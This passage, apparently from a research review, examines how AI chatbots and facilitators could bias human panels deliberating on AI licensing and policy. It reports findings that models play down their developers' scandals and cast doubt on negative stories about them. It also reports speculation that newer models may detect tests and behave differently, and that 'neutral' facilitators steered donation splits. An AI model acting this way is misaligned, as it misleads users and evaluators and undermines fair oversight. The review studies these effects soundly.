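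Estimates from models released since March 2026 vary even less than those from older models, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points instead of 5.5. More expensive models gave higher estimates, typically 7.0 per cent at the bottom of the price range and 13.2 per cent at the top. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates.

The models also agreed on the cause. When they had to pick one of four, they named loss of control over AI in 88 per cent of answers, competitive pressure in 10 per cent, and malicious use or failures inside organisations in almost none. This agreement could influence a licensing debate, because guarding against loss of control calls for different licence conditions than preventing misuse.

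Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgements. Eighteen per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and the training data may include the published survey. A panel that read the survey and then treated the chatbot's answer as a second opinion could be counting the same evidence twice. Kauk also used only one English prompt, so other wordings might produce a wider spread of answers.

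There seems to be no systematic audit of models' positions on AI regulation, pauses or liability, as distinct from their risk estimates. The available evidence is informal. The AI vendor Opper asked six models about a pause, and all six voted against it. The reasons given were that a pause would hand the lead to irresponsible developers and delay medical breakthroughs. In another Opper test, five models supported oversight of AI and Grok 4.1 Fast opposed it. Two informal votes are far too few to establish a pattern, but if larger tests found the same results, a shared advisor would tend to push panels toward regulation and away from a moratorium.

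The companies that make these advisors also take part in the policy debate. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a plan for regulating frontier AI, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. All three want independent outsiders to test models before release, but they disagree about how much power the US government should have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was publicly resisting anything like "an FDA for AI". A panel debating pre-release tests may therefore be taking advice from products whose makers have already taken a position on them, though whether the advice reflects that position is unknown.

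Direct questions about policy could also miss a slant. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a test model known to express scepticism about AI regulation when it discusses specific legislation. Such a model could give balanced answers about regulation in general but a slanted account of a licensing bill.

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the salary that models predicted by about 10 per cent. If models similarly inflate the economic value of AI, they will overstate what a licensing delay would cost.

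Models' stated preferences may not match their choices either. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but when choosing which should make a prediction, they tended to pick the algorithm even where the humans had performed better. A chatbot might likewise endorse human oversight when a panellist asks about it, then omit it when drafting a rule.

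### How far models agree on other issues

On most contested issues, models agree much less than they do about extinction risk. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 debates from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport. They required five models to choose between two sides in each debate, using six neutral wordings and repeating each wording 15 times.

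The models were nearly unanimous on 26 issues (24.3 per cent), meaning that the share of answers in favour differed by less than 10 percentage points between any two models. On 12 issues, at least two models differed by more than 80 points. All five models answered yes every time when asked whether AI benefits society, but that doesn't imply a view on licensing, where they could be nearly unanimous or sharply divided. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may agree more or less often.

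Wording can matter even when researchers try to keep it neutral. On medical marijuana and space colonisation, the average share in favour was 83.3 per cent, or five sixths. This suggests that one of the six wordings reversed every model's answer, or that someone swapped the labels on its two sides.

Adding arguments to the prompt often changed the answer. When Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it sided against the law every time. After the researchers added one argument in favour, it did so only 6.7 per cent of the time. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so two panellists using the same model could get opposite advice if their searches found different pages. Panels using different models could also get the same advice if all their searches led to one prominent report.

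Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 24 issues, mostly international disputes. All nine models' answers favored the same side on 11 issues in the paper's detailed results, though its introduction gives the number as 8. The researchers then tried to change the answers by adding arguments, reversing the question or translating it. The stance stayed the same through every variation in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue.

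Translating the prompt had the largest effect. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. The model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, consistently supported the Chinese government, while most of the other models opposed it. A licensing panel that works in several languages may therefore get different answers from the same model, particularly on whether regulation would make one country fall behind another.

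### Partiality toward the model's own developer

A chatbot may also favour the company that made it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models, three from each of seven companies, on 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 prompt templates to ask questions such as whether the story was accurate or whether the user should cancel a subscription. Two of the questions are close to a licensing panel's work: whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more, and how regulators should respond.

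Other models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable its language and content were to the company and how completely it covered the story. Raw averages would be misleading, because some companies have had worse scandals and some models are kinder to everyone. The researchers therefore separated these influences with a statistical model:

score = overall average + model + story + judge + template + θ × own-company term + error

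The own-company term is +½ when the story is about the model's developer and −½ when it is about another company. θ thus measures the extra favour a developer gets from its own models. It would be 1 if the models were as favourable as possible to their developer and as unfavourable as possible to other companies.

| Company | θ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
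| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their makers' controversies. The study found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The effect was about 0.6 points on the five-point scale for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI. A user could hardly detect either effect from a single conversation.

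Models may protect their makers partly by doubting the source. A keyword search flagged 22 per cent of the Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic as possibly suggesting that the story was fabricated, compared with 9 per cent of their answers about other companies. Only two models, both Anthropic's, sometimes disclosed who made them and advised users to discount the answer accordingly.

The experiment does not show why the partiality arises. Finke and Casper suggest that companies may have deliberately trained models to be partial, that the partiality may be a side effect of training, or that models may have developed a goal of protecting their developer. They note that at each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial, but this is weak evidence of a trend because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.031 and its much older GPT-4o scored 0.032. The newest models may also be better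 at recognising a test and behaving differently in it.

If all five panellists use Grok, they all get a slightly flattering picture of xAI. With models from five companies, each panellist may get a favourable account of a different company, and some of the bias should cancel out in the discussion. But θ only measures how a model treats its developer relative to rivals, so all seven values could be zero even if every model favoured the AI industry as a whole. That shared bias would matter more to a panel discussing a licensing rule than any preference for one company, because the rule applies to the whole industry.

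### Edits that change a position

Panellists may also ask a chatbot to improve something they have written. Tsirtsis and colleagues based their network simulation on tests in which nine models edited texts on 13 contested topics, none of them AI policy. They told the models to preserve each text's meaning and voice. Software then scored the original and edited versions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the shift was the difference between the two scores. The main analysis left out edits that switched sides, because users would probably notice and reject those.

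The models still shifted the texts, and models from different companies mostly shifted them in similar directions. A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions they favoured, and atheism and the death penalty among those they pushed against. So a panel could drift in one direction even if its members all used different writing assistants.

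Part of this may be a general tendency to write positively. In the main test of improving social media posts, Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Triedman and Shmatikov's models also took the "pro" side on most issues. If models do tend to write positively, their edits might help whichever proposal the panel is debating, and it would matter whether that proposal was "require a licence" or "allow release without a licence".

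A model's stated opinions only roughly predict how its edits will shift the views expressed in posts (the correlation was 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to make posts less favourable.

For the network simulation, the researchers used Gemma's edits to estimate where a post at any point on the scale would end up. A fixed share of users sent all their posts through the AI. It edited their posts in each of 100 rounds, so it kept pushing opinions that its earlier edits had already moved.

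This is how a modest editing bias became a long-run shift up to 8.9 times as large. The simulation assumes that users accept every edit and that readers take the edited post as the writer's real opinion. Either assumption could fail, especially on a small panel, where a member can say in person that the AI overstated the point.

The company that deploys a model can also introduce bias through its instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which Grok adds context to users' posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's statements supported a post's position more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline to challenge mainstream narratives, the bias was no longer statistically significant. A panel's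 organisers therefore need to test the product that members will use, with its instructions in place, and not just the underlying model.

### Simulated discussions with an advisor

In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated both the people and their advisor. Language models played people with assigned characteristics such as age, religion and political leaning. Each simulated person rated a statement on a five-point scale and gave a short reason, then saw another person's response and, in most conditions, an AI advisor's. This continued for seven rounds, with each simulated person's memory limited to the last four interactions.

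The 50 statements covered topics such as bioethics, economic policy, and technology and governance. The paper reports 50,000 discussions in total, although its design implies 50,000 for each of the three models it used.

The researchers told the advisor to agree, disagree or stay neutral. They gave it the person's answer, a profile of the person, or no information about them. They measured the advisor's influence as the absolute difference between the average final ratings with and without it.

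In mixed groups, a neutral advisor that knew nothing about the person changed the average rating by 0.069 points. A disagreeing advisor changed it by 0.123 points with no information, by 0.098 when it knew the person's answer and by 0.211 when it had the profile. On the licensing panel's scale from 0 to 10, the smallest effect would be about 0.25 × 0.69, or 0.17 points, and the largest about 0.53. Profiles also made agreeing advisors more influential, though less so than disagreeing ones, and made no significant difference to neutral ones. If people responded in the same way, a chatbot that takes a side would influence a panel more if it remembered its user.

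In groups of similar people, the neutral advisor's effect was nearly twice as large, at 0.123, while the disagreeing advisor's was almost unchanged, at 0.128. Grisold and Schneider conclude that like-minded people reinforce one another's views and that a neutral advisor moderates them. They suggest that regulators could require chatbots to include an instruction to be neutral, but warn that this could reduce the diversity of views.

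The measure can't show whether the advisor made like-minded groups more moderate because, as the paper acknowledges, an absolute difference has no direction. A group that moves 0.123 points toward the extreme gets the same score as one that moves 0.123 points toward the middle. Random differences between runs also count as influence, and they inflate small effects more than large ones. The like-minded groups had four members instead of seven, so their averages may have varied more by chance, which could explain part of the apparent increase. Comparing two sets of runs without an advisor would show how much of the effect is noise, and reporting each group's distance from the midpoint would show whether it became more moderate.

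The results are also hard to apply to a particular question. The three models broadly agreed on which kinds of advisor had the most influence, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.96, but the correlations for individual statements were only 0.30 to 0.38. Even if the averages are right, they are of little use for predicting how far an advisor would move opinion on licensing.

### Models as stand-ins for people

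Simulations like these can show that a mechanism is possible, and audits can show that many models give the same message, but neither method measures how people respond. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test on humans, because simulated people can vary less within social groups than real people do and can react differently to influence.

Triedman and Shmatikov describe further problems that Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell raised in 2025. Small changes in a question's format can change a model's answers considerably. A model that matches a culture's views on some issues may not match them on others, and models told to adopt a particular perspective answer more erratically than people do. However, Park and colleagues found in 2024 that simulated individuals could give answers similar to those of real people with the same demographic characteristics. This is encouraging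 for predicting survey answers, but it doesn't show that simulated people would change their minds for the same reasons as real people.

If a researcher used Kauk's 241 models as a simulated expert panel on AI policy, the panel's opinions would start with only a fifth of the real researchers' standard deviation, so most of the convergence would have happened before the discussion began. Giving the models different profiles would add variety, but the designer would be choosing how much. The same concern applies to the simulated people in Anthis and colleagues' AI safety budget deliberations.

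An audit can estimate the formal models' parameters b (the advisor's consistent lean) and k (how strongly it adapts its message to each user). Measuring w, the weight people give the advice, requires human participants. A simulated panellist has every recent message in its prompt when it gives its next rating, but a real panellist may skim the chatbot's answer, distrust it, or forget it before the meeting.

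## Experiments in which one AI mediates or facilitates a human group

Researchers have tested AI mediators and facilitators on groups of people discussing British politics, charity donations and Dutch climate policy. Each topic resembles part of AI safety policy. Privatising the health service divides people over values, as licensing frontier AI models does. Splitting a donation is much like splitting a safety budget, and climate rules impose costs now to reduce a risk later. People have probably thought more about health care and climate policy than about frontier models, so an AI might shift opinions on licensing more than it did in these experiments.

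### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Google DeepMind named its AI mediator after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the UK. Most groups had five members and spent about an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

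For each question, members first spent five minutes privately writing their opinion in no more than 200 words. The system's drafting model turned these opinions into candidate group statements. Its reward model predicted how members would rank the candidates, and a simulated election used those predictions to choose which drafts members would see. Members rated and ranked these drafts, then wrote private critiques of the winner. The system then repeated these steps, using the critiques and the winning statement as well as the original opinions. After ranking the revised drafts, members chose between the best original statement and the best revision.

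Every winning statement had therefore passed two rounds of voting, a simulated one among all the drafts and a real one among the few that members saw. The voting rule satisfied independence of clones, which means that near-identical drafts don't split the vote. This is useful because language models often write several versions of one idea. If three drafts all proposed licensing only the largest models, a simple vote for a favourite could divide their supporters and let a less popular proposal win.

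Both models were versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model, further trained on data from people who had gone through the procedure. In a 2026 paper about the system, Tessler and colleagues note that the small, dated reward model outperformed a large general-purpose model, mainly because of that training. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the simulated election did the most to win members' endorsement, a step that is missing when a panel simply asks a chatbot for a consensus statement.

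### What it did to statements and opinions

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received brief training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The AI's statements were about a fifth longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. The AI's lead was modest, and professional mediators might well do better than these amateurs, who did not get a critique round.

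Critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. All of them wrote critiques, then ranked statements that the system had generated with and without those critiques. They ranked the ones generated with the critiques higher.

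Tessler and colleagues measured division with a group agreement score, the gap between the share of members who agree with a proposition and the share who disagree. If four of five members agree and one disagrees, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. Group agreement rose after AI-mediated deliberation but not when people exchanged opinions without a mediator.

A rise in the group agreement score means that more members ended up on the same side. It can't show whether the group became more extreme, because the score ignores how strongly people agree. The licensing panel that starts at 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 scores 80 because it has four supporters and one neutral member. It scores 100 whether it ends at 8, 8, 8, 8 and 9 or at 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7.

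Members generally moved to the side that the majority already held. Conformity may explain part of this, but something about reading, ranking and criticising a shared text also seems to matter. People who exchanged opinions without a mediator could see what the others thought too, yet their groups did not become less divided.

The original statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many members held them, and the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their share. The researchers measured this by comparing numerical representations of the meaning of each statement and each member's opinion. Outside raters also found no significant difference between the AI's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority view. Support for the majority position still grew, which is possible because a statement can address an objection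 without changing its conclusion. For example, a statement that recommends licences might include a sentence about protecting small developers in response to an opponent of licensing.

The researchers then repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were chosen to match the UK population. The assembly had 200 members, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Division fell again, and on controversial issues the separate groups tended to move in the same direction.

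Groups' opinions could move in parallel because a shared mediator steered them, or because the groups came from one population and found the same arguments convincing. The researchers checked whether biases in the AI's statements predicted how members changed their minds, and found no statistical relationship. This is reassuring, but only to the extent that they could measure bias in a statement accurately. A stronger test would be to randomly assign groups to mediators built on different models and check whether the groups' opinions still moved the same way.

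### The dispute over consensus

The Habermas Machine searches for statements that group members will endorse, which some philosophers and political theorists think is the wrong goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, argues that generating consensus artificially raises problems about the nature of the resulting agreement and about moral inclusivity. Part of the argument is that the system's design is based on a misreading of Habermas. As Zaghouani (2026) summarises it in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as the goal around which to structure deliberation. This is presumably because people cannot argue productively unless they agree on things like everyone's right to object.

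Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design puts too much weight on agreement, keeps participation private and reduces people to writing and rating opinions. A language model also helped set the agenda by generating the candidate questions, from which the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. A commentary in Communications of the ACM accepts the statistics but calls the underlying view of deliberation overly simplistic.

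Palomo Hernández also suggests that publicising a benevolent use of AI could make people less worried about it and so less inclined to demand regulation, which would suit Google. This is speculative, but there would be a clear conflict of interest if a licensing panel used the system, because the company that built it would need a licence.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues answer part of the criticism by defining common ground, the aim of mediation, as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. It can be a statement of what the group agrees and disagrees on, which then sets the agenda for a vote or negotiation. It can also be an agreement that the process was fair, even among people who dislike the result. They write that AI should support discussion and not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective".

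The 2024 experiments tested statements of shared belief, which can leave out disagreements. Suppose that on a five-member licensing panel, two members want compulsory licences, two want voluntary testing and one is undecided. All five could sincerely endorse the statement that developers should test their most capable models thoroughly before release. That statement would probably win the election among candidate statements, but a minister who read it would not learn that the panel had split on the question it met to answer. The system could instead write a statement describing the split, which would be more useful and which all five could also endorse because it would be true. The experiments do not show how often the system would do this, or whether members' opinions would still converge after reading such a statement.

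Zaghouani proposes requiring each draft to include at least one minority critique and a line that names the unresolved conflicts. The system would then choose among drafts with a broader score:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects each cluster of opinion, diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters, and erasure is a penalty for leaving out important critiques. Participants' representatives would help to set the four weights in advance. If the weights on coverage, diversity and erasure (β, γ and δ) are all zero, the system goes back to maximising endorsement.

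Nobody has yet tested this proposal. One weakness is that it measures coverage and erasure by text similarity, and software can rate opposite statements, such as "licences should be compulsory" and "licences should not be compulsory", as very similar. Zaghouani recommends human raters for judging whether a statement represents people fairly.

Larger groups would make disagreement harder to preserve. Tessler and colleagues warn that maximising endorsement among thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. They suggest working in stages. A thousand people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, each with its own statement. The system would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally between the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But if a minority of 100 people were spread across the tables, one at each, their views might barely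 appear in any table's statement.

The system also relies on people to report their opinions honestly. Participants in a small experiment have little reason to lie. A public consultation on AI rules would attract companies and campaigners with much more at stake, and some might learn from repeated use which exaggerations change the result.

### Live discussion with real money

In a live chat, both an AI facilitator and the group members can propose compromises. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators with groups of three who decided how to divide real donations, worth $7,200 in total, among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately chose a split among three of the charities, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, then privately chose again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the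 final payout, so every group had a reason to agree, with or without an AI.

The first experiment, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same brief instruction to help the group reach consensus on an exact split. The second experiment, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared groups that had one of two styles of AI facilitator with groups that had no AI. One facilitator summarised views and pointed out agreements and tensions. The other watched for specific problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and usually responded with a question. Both had instructions to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own.

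The researchers measured consensus with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone gives identical answers and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance. They converted it to a scale from 0 to 100:

consensus = (300 × alpha + 100) ÷ 4

A score of 100 means all three members chose the same split, and 25 is the level of agreement expected by chance. The table gives averages from the larger experiment.

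| | No AI | Summarising AI | Problem-spotting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Consensus after discussion | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Global Fund for Women's share, compared with no AI | | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance in messages per member | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

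Neither facilitator raised consensus significantly. They had very little room to do so, because groups without AI started at 88.7 and closed nearly two thirds of the gap to 100. More than half of those groups ended in almost perfect agreement. The experiment therefore can't show whether these facilitators would increase agreement among people who really disagreed.

The AI facilitators changed some decisions, though they had no apparent effect on consensus scores. The Global Fund for Women, which supports women's rights organisations, received a smaller share in groups with either facilitator. The larger of the two decreases was 5.5 percentage points, about a sixth of what a charity would get from an equal three-way split. In the smaller experiment, groups with the Gemini facilitator gave unusually large shares to an animal welfare charity.

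The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance. With nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 chances to find a difference, but the result for the Global Fund for Women (p < 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for 18 comparisons. The analysis compared final allocations instead of changes during discussion, so chance differences in members' initial preferences could account for part of the gap. If the statistical test treated the three members of each group as independent, it also overstated the certainty of the result, because people who have just agreed on a split give nearly the same answer. The steering effect is plausible but needs replication.

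### How a neutral summary might steer a group

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators steered groups by repeating what members had said. When someone proposes an unusual split and the AI restates it, the numbers can become an anchor that pulls later judgements toward it. The repetition may also make the proposal seem more legitimate. Consistent with this, the facilitators tended to cause larger shifts for charities on which unaided participants disagreed more.

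One transcript shows how this could happen. A member of a group with the basic Gemini facilitator said they had split the money equally between two animal charities and given nothing to orphans, but could easily change. Another had set aside 20 per cent for the orphans. The AI restated both positions, and the second member offered to go up to 50 per cent for each animal charity. The AI then proposed this 50/50/0 split to the group, and all three members accepted it within a minute. The AI did ask twice whether anyone wanted to leave something for the orphans. The group might have reached the same decision without it, since all three favoured animals from the start.

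GPT-5 mini intervened more directly in another group. It began by proposing three splits, one of which it labelled "urgent need". One member chose that split without giving a reason. The AI then averaged the members' numbers. When that member accepted the average, the AI used it as the member's position in the next calculation, so its own output became part of its input. Acemoglu and colleagues use a mathematical model to warn about this kind of feedback. The group ran out of time before it agreed.

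Anchoring does not fully explain the main result. Repeating unusual proposals could push a charity's share up or down, so it would reduce donations to the Global Fund for Women only if the AI repeated low figures more often than high ones, or if low figures had more influence. The fall was also larger with the facilitator that mostly asked questions, but if summaries caused the effect, it should have been larger with the one that summarised. The question-asking facilitator may have repeated proposals while asking about them, and may also have prompted doubts about particular charities. Researchers could test for anchoring by having an AI restate a randomly chosen member's proposal and measuring how far the final split moves toward it.

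A panel dividing an AI safety budget between model testing, incident monitoring and enforcement could be influenced in the same way. An AI might shift several per cent of the money through the order in which it recaps members' proposals or its choice of which proposal to put to the group. Organisers could reduce this risk by collecting each member's preferred split before the discussion and showing all the splits at once.

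### Feeling included and being included

Participants tended to prefer discussions with an AI facilitator, and many said this was because it made sure everyone was heard. But messages were spread about as unevenly among members as before, and members wrote slightly fewer overall. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

Not all participants shared the illusion. Immediately after each round, those who had used an AI facilitator felt no more heard than those who had not. When participants explained their preferences, it was mainly those who preferred an AI who mentioned feeling included, while those who preferred to do without one usually said that their group had already agreed. Message counts are also an incomplete measure of inclusion, because a quiet member may change everyone's mind with one message.

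In the comparison of models, GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, nearly six times as many as the three human members combined. Participants still preferred GPT-5 mini and Gemini to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less.

People who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer having no AI. Members of an AI policy panel usually care a great deal, so they may welcome an AI facilitator. Their satisfaction would be poor evidence that the facilitator had treated them equally or had not influenced their decision.

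### Why only one design reduced disagreement

The two sets of results probably differ in large part because they used different questions. Tessler and colleagues chose potentially divisive political issues, so there was disagreement for a mediator to reduce. In the charity task, members began close together, had the same information and could increase their influence by agreeing.

The comparison groups also differed. People who exchanged opinions without the Habermas Machine had nobody to turn those opinions into a proposal. In the charity experiments, a member of an unaided group could suggest a 50/30/20 split in the live chat, and two others could accept it within seconds. Members were already doing much of a mediator's job themselves, so adding an AI made less difference.

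The format may also matter. The Habermas Machine had members write their opinions before they saw anyone else's, then gave them one text to rank and criticise without social pressure. It could use all their opinions at once, whereas a live facilitator has to respond within seconds to whoever has just spoken. Five minutes also leaves little time to reconsider a political belief. Still, live facilitation can increase agreement when members have something to learn from one another. It did so in the job-candidate experiment by Córdova and colleagues, whether the AI addressed the whole group or each member privately.

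These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differ in all these ways at once. To separate them, researchers would need to give the same divisive question to some groups with a written AI mediator, some with a live AI facilitator, and some with no AI.

A licensing panel would combine features of both designs. Its members would disagree from the start, as in the British experiments, but they would also talk to each other directly. An AI that drafts statements between meetings and one that occasionally comments during them could both change what the panel recommends. It seems fairly clear that the first has more scope to reduce disagreement, though the evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate.

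### Facilitators that add missing perspectives

An AI can also be set up to broaden a discussion instead of seeking agreement. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches in discussions of Dutch climate policy. Sixteen master's students formed four groups of four. Each group discussed compulsory energy improvements to homes in one session and offshore wind power in the other, with a different AI each time. Every session had five rounds. In each round, the students chatted for two and a half minutes, then the chat paused for a message from the AI.

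The common-ground AI summarised points of agreement and disagreement and suggested a compromise or a next step. The missing-perspectives AI drew on a national survey of more than 12,000 people. The researchers had sorted the respondents into clusters and used a language model to turn each cluster into a persona with a background, attitudes and typical arguments. During the discussion, the AI picked a persona whose view nobody had expressed, looked up evidence and presented that persona's objections. Both AIs could search the same balanced collection of documents.

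With the common-ground AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy. With the missing-perspectives AI, most groups became more moderate, and fewer people moved toward their group's initial lean. The number who moved against that lean did not increase, so the AI seems mainly to have kept people from changing their opinions.

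This fits the persuasive-arguments account of group polarization. Summarizing a one-sided discussion repeats its one-sided arguments, while adding a missing perspective introduces the other side. The students also rated the missing-perspectives AI higher for bringing in new arguments, and somewhat higher for making it easier to disagree with the dominant view. This AI did not increase their respect or empathy for people with other opinions.

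But the experiment is far too small to settle the matter. Two out of four would be the most likely result if each group were equally likely to move in either direction. The groups began with different average opinions, and each discussed a different policy with each AI, so the topic may explain some of the differences. The experiment also had no condition without AI, so the common-ground AI may have failed to prevent ordinary group polarization rather than caused it. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not conclusive.

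In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) used a similar idea in a three-day student assembly on making a campus more sustainable. The 19 delegates had volunteered, and most already cared about the subject. In small groups, they spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts while an AI transcribed the conversation. The AI then described three absent people whom the decisions might affect and explained what each might object to.

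Delegates said this raised points they had missed, though they found the AI's own suggested questions too general. Their reported empathy for people with different views rose, but they had talked to each other all day and there was no control group, so the AI may not have been the cause. The AI did affect their work, as several of the people it invented were local small-business owners, and two groups went on to recommend questions about the effects on small businesses.

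Whoever chooses the missing perspectives steers what a group worries about, even if the steering is welcome. Xia and colleagues at least based their choices on a large survey, whereas the Empty Chair's model invented stakeholders from the transcript and a short description of the assembly. On a licensing panel, such a model might repeatedly speak for start-up founders who fear the cost of compliance, or for people who fear losing control of AI. The models in Kauk's audit almost never named malicious use as the most likely cause of a catastrophe, so they might well leave out people who worry mainly about misuse.

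One delegate warned that the tool could "stifle diverse voices" if organisers used it instead of inviting people. The delegate suggested that it list missing points without attributing them to realistic characters. A licensing panel could use such a list to decide which people to invite to its next meeting.

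## Experiments with personal assistants and AI group members

An AI mediator or facilitator serves a whole group at once. On a real policy panel, each member may instead bring a personal assistant, or AI agents may take part as members. Researchers have tested both arrangements, mostly on hiring decisions, familiar political issues and abstract shapes. Two experiments were about the use of AI itself, one on police scanning faces in public and the other on AI in health care, so they are closer to AI safety policy than the rest.

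### One AI for the group or one for each member

The job-candidate experiment by Córdova and colleagues comes closest to testing what happens when members share an AI, because it compares one facilitator for the whole group with a private facilitator for each member. The task was what psychologists call a hidden profile, in which the facts that favour the best option are scattered among the members. Each of three candidates for a faculty post had ten ratings. All members saw the same four, and each member also saw two that the others did not. Candidate A was the best, with four "exceptional" ratings against three each for B and C. But A looked best on one member's sheet, B on another's and C on the third's, so the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling its information.

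Groups in such tasks tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Without AI, they mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six privately held ratings of candidate A, compared with 1.9 with private facilitators and 2.3 with a group facilitator. The average with a group facilitator was significantly higher than without AI, but not significantly higher than with private facilitators.

The group facilitator had two advantages in drawing out facts. First, its instructions listed the kinds of facts each member held, such as funding or teaching, though not the ratings themselves. A private facilitator's instructions listed these only for its own member. Second, the group facilitator made its requests in public, which alerted the other two members that their colleague might have something to add. In the group condition, 59 per cent of people saw a message nudging a quiet member, compared with 22 per cent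 in the private condition. The AI may well have nudged someone in a similar share of groups in both conditions, since if each of three members has a 22 per cent chance of a nudge, there is a 53 per cent chance that at least one gets it.

Even so, the two versions tied at 26 correct decisions, against 15 without AI. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private help may do more to help members turn the facts they know into a correct vote, but the evidence is thin. In 40 of the groups with private facilitators, at least one member ended the discussion with enough facts to see that A was best, and 23 of those groups chose A. With the group facilitator, 23 of 41 such groups did. Private help looks better only where two or three members had enough facts (11 of 13 groups chose A, against 16 of 23), and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

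A group counted as right only if all three members voted for A, so anything that makes groups unanimous can raise the score. The published odds ratios imply that 23 groups were unanimous without AI, 37 with private facilitators and 38 with the group facilitator. Most of the additional unanimous groups were therefore right. Compared with no AI, private facilitators produced 11 more unanimous groups that were right and 3 more that were wrong, while the group facilitator produced 11 more that were right and 4 more that were wrong.

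*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event, again with the relevant facts scattered among members. An AI facilitator got the least engaged members to participate more, and groups shared more information, but neither the AI nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, and their facilitator challenged early agreement with devil's-advocate messages. Their task was also easier than hidden-profile tasks in which all members start out favouring the same wrong option.

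All the private facilitators ran on GPT-5, so they were as much a shared advisor as the group facilitator was. The experiment therefore compares public with private help from a shared model, and it can't show what would happen if members' assistants came from different companies. Participants rated the group facilitator higher on seven of eight questions, and one participant with a private facilitator disliked that the AI "had different responses for every group member".

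### Reflecting with an AI before the discussion

A personal assistant can also be used only before the group meets. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, everyone read a short neutral primer. For the next seven minutes, some people talked to a chatbot, some answered written reflection questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

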